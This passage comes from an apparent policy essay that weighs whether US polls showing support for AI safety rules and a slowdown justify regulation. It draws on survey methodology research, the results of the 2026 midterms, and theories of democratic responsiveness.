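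A short deadline for reporting incidents helps only once a company knows that an incident has happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own tests and told the public the next day, so even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have brought the news out sooner. An annual audit has a better chance of catching an underlying fault such as OpenAI's unmonitored tests. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, but they do not begin for large developers until 2028.

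None of these requirements lets a state stop a release. They still have effects well beyond the three states, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California and anyone can read a framework published there. Most voters told AIPI they would accept state laws until Congress acts.

Federal officials have been less willing to accept state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, on the grounds that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. The simplest way to stop the states would have been a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove one from a budget bill.

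## Whether the poll is a reason to slow or regulate AI

Congress can learn from a poll what people want, but whether it should act on that is a separate question. People who cite polls like the September one in support of new AI laws rarely spell out how they get from one to the other. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Most Americans want more safety from AI companies and a slower pace of development.
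2. These are real and fairly stable opinions.
3. People would keep them after learning what safety and a slower pace would cost.
4. Government should act on opinions like these.

Therefore, government should slow or regulate AI.

The conclusion covers two quite different policies. Regulation could mean little more than publishing test results, while a slowdown by law would affect every company's plans. The premises may be strong enough to support regulation but not a slowdown.

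### Do most people want both?

In the September poll, 73% of respondents favored putting safety first and 55% called a slowdown good, but the two groups may overlap only partly. These totals show only that at least 28% of respondents held both views. A person can also call a slowdown good without wanting the government to order one.

Quinnipiac's poll from the following week answers much of this objection. In it, 86% favored requiring independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least 63% gave both answers. The first premise holds if "slower" is left vague, but it would not support a halt, since CBS News found that most Americans don't want to stop AI development.

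### Are these real opinions?

Doubts about the second premise go back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he studied the answers that the same group of Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides on policy questions, in no particular direction. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. Converse concluded that on some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

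On this simple model, the correlation between two rounds of answers equals the share of people with firm opinions, because those people repeat their answers and everyone else answers at random. The correlation of 0.64 between Annenberg's two surveys would mean that 64% had firm views on AI's effect on the country and 36% were guessing. Converse's policy questions mostly came out between 0.3 and 0.5, so opinions on AI look firmer, though Annenberg's surveys were only about four months apart. Christopher Achen reanalyzed Converse's data in 1975 and blamed much of the instability on vague questions. Someone with a settled view of AI might still waver between "somewhat negative" and "equal".

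People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. In an experiment that George Bishop and three colleagues published in 1980, interviewers asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that didn't exist. About a third of respondents took a position on it. Far fewer did when the interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

Suppose a third of the September respondents were answering that way when they chose between safe development and staying ahead. If they split evenly, they added about 17 points to each side, and 90% of the people with real opinions chose safety. If they all picked safety because it sounded nicer, only 40% of all respondents really favored safety, against 23% for staying ahead. Safety leads in both cases, but in the second its real supporters are a minority of adults. The slowdown result is less vulnerable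 to this problem, because 32% of respondents took no side and 55% still called a slowdown good.

In June, 56% of Verasight's respondents felt too unfamiliar with the situation to say whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety. Yet 89% of the same sample wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, so at least 45% supported that rule while feeling unable to answer the trust question. Their support may still be a real opinion rather than what Converse called a non-attitude, because the rule is a general principle, while the trust question concerned the government's dispute with Anthropic, which many people had missed. Similarly, airline passengers may feel strongly that someone should inspect aircraft without knowing which agency certifies them.

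Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the classic reply to Converse in *The Rational Public* (1992). They compared more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words over half a century, and found no significant change in opinion on more than half of them. When opinion did change, it was usually for an understandable reason, such as a war or a recession. If individuals' errors are random, they largely cancel out in a big sample, so the public as a whole can be steadier and more sensible than most of its members.

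Opinion on AI has partly behaved this way, since Annenberg's national figures held steady while many individuals changed their answers. But errors cancel only when they are independent, and people who take their views from the same politician tend to err in the same direction. In the Rutgers University survey, for example, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The national figure hardly moved from 46% because the two swings offset each other. The most likely cause of the swings is the change of president.

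The parties differed much less on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoring strict regulation. General support for regulation therefore seems real and fairly stable. Opinion on any particular bill is probably much less firm, and could split along party lines within weeks if Trump publicly backed or opposed it.

### Would the opinions survive the costs?

Support for a policy often falls once people hear about its drawbacks. In January 2019 the health research organization KFF found that 56% of Americans favored a national health plan, but only 37% did if it meant higher taxes for most people. A similar 19-point drop would leave support at 36% for an AI slowdown and 67% for independent safety standards. Quinnipiac's question on standards had already mentioned one drawback, slower development.

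Information can also raise support. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas invited random samples of customers to spend a weekend studying energy options and questioning experts. The share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. A similar weekend on AI, with engineers, union officials and military planners answering questions, would test the third premise far better than another short poll.

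A more cynical objection is that Americans would use AI less if they were really so worried about it. Economists tend to trust what people do over what they say. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and more than a quarter used AI every day.

People can use a product without endorsing how its makers develop it. Someone who drives to work every day can want stricter crash tests. Many people have little choice, since 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use AI. A person who gives up chatbots is inconvenienced without changing any company's plans, whereas a law would bind every company. It is therefore consistent to want a slowdown while still using ChatGPT.

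In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans, which suggests that using AI doesn't mean approving of it. Annenberg found that frequent users were less negative about AI's effect on the country, but in Just Capital's poll daily users were more in favor of pausing or slowing down AI than the general public was.

The cynical objection is right that ordinary people would lose something in a slowdown. A translator who relies on AI would lose out if a better version came a year late. But she would still have the version she uses now, so her present use doesn't show how much she would mind the delay. The third premise is plausible for safety standards, but there is too little evidence to judge it for a slowdown of any real length.

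### Does AI matter enough to voters?

The fourth premise concerns how much people care about the issue, since a government that acted on every majority opinion would spend time on things few people care much about. In August, Ipsos asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the results had no separate category for AI. The economy, unemployment and jobs came first with 22%, followed by threats to democracy with 13% and corruption with 11%. "Other" received 7%, so at most 7% named AI, unless people who feared losing their jobs to it gave answers that Ipsos counted under jobs.

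Other polls before the election had similar results. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) reported in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* which one issue registered voters most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Respondents answered in their own words, and too few mentioned AI for it to reach the 4% needed for the published list. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

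The midterms of 3 November were a better test, but measures of how much AI mattered to voters range from 1% to over half. The lowest is from Brent Buchanan's Republican polling firm, Cygnal, which found AI at the very bottom of the list of what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The highest is from CBS News' exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The table also draws on EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

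| What the pollster measured | Pollster and date | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI as what drove the vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% | Mills |
| AI data centers as the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | 3% | Reason |
| Data-center construction as extremely important to the vote | Gallup, 1–19 October | 30%, against 47% for Iran | EconoTimes |
| AI among the most important issues for the vote | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 35%, against 85% for the economy | EconoTimes |
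| Data centers as a major factor in the vote | CBS News, exit polls | Over half | CBS News |

Most of the spread comes from how many issues a voter could pick. Hardly anyone picked AI as their first concern, but a third or more of voters picked it as one of several. Three of the five rows are also about data centers, which people may oppose because of electricity bills or water use without having a view on AI safety.

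Voters opposed data centers most clearly where they could vote on them directly. By Mills's count, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Reason, writing the day after the election, counted 39). Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms hostile to data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

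It is harder to show that AI decided who won Congress. Democrats took control, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger over data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member's record on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also around 87%, boosters were about as likely to lose as other House Republicans.

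Some of the evidence points the other way. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to their opponents having turned against data centers too, which left little to campaign on. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been the most likely to try the message. In the CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. About four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), and unhappiness with prices, rather than AI, could explain much of the Democratic victory.

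AI seems to have mattered in the midterms mainly because of data centers' effects on neighborhoods and electricity bills. None of these results shows that worry about rogue agents or poor safety testing decided a race.

Still, low salience is a weak reason to ignore an opinion, because it indicates what politicians risk by doing nothing, not what voters want them to do. Hardly anyone would want to abolish aircraft inspections, even though few would name them as the country's most important problem. Cygnal's respondents ranked AI last among their reasons for voting, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

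### How often policy follows opinion

Majorities often don't get their way in the United States. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people, scored the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Middle-income support seemed to influence policy when considered alone, but it had almost no separate influence once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups. Even changes that about 80% of the public favored happened only 43% of the time.

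Critics think this result is too bleak. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and argued that it could miss ordinary citizens' real influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that on those the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real influence. That is a fair point about democracy, but it also means most people get their way more often than the headline result suggests.

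AI could be one of the issues that divide the two groups. High earners in Quinnipiac's March poll were unusually hopeful about AI, though that doesn't show that they oppose regulation. The industry also has money to spend. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include a co-founder of OpenAI, announced about $100 million in funding when it started in August 2025. But Chow found that the groups spending in favor of AI struggled to win despite their money.

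In Verasight's survey, 80% of respondents would let the government block a risky AI system. Judging by the historical record, such a law had a slightly less than even chance of passing within four years. None of the bills that would create this power had passed by early December, less than six months after the survey.

### Should officials defer to the public on technical risk?

Whether policy should follow public opinion is a separate question from how often it does. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The Rutgers survey gives some support to Burke's view. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average, about what they would have got by guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

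Ordinary people also judge risk differently from specialists. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed how many deaths each caused per year. The students and League members also cared whether an accident could kill many people at once and whether the people at risk had any control over it. People can fear one huge accident more than many small ones without being mistaken about the facts.

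The 73% can't help answer technical questions, such as whether a test reliably detects a dangerous ability. But how much danger to accept in return for faster progress is a question of values, and an engineer at an AI company has no more authority on it than anyone else. Deferring to specialists is also harder on AI than on bridges, because AI specialists disagree so widely about the chance of a disaster and many of the best informed work for the companies.

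An official could therefore reasonably cite the polls as a reason to require safety tests, and leave specialists to design them. The public could also legitimately decide how long a delay to accept, but Ipsos didn't ask about that. The official would still have a duty to act if the polls changed. If there were good evidence that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government should stop its release even if 73% of Americans were unconcerned.
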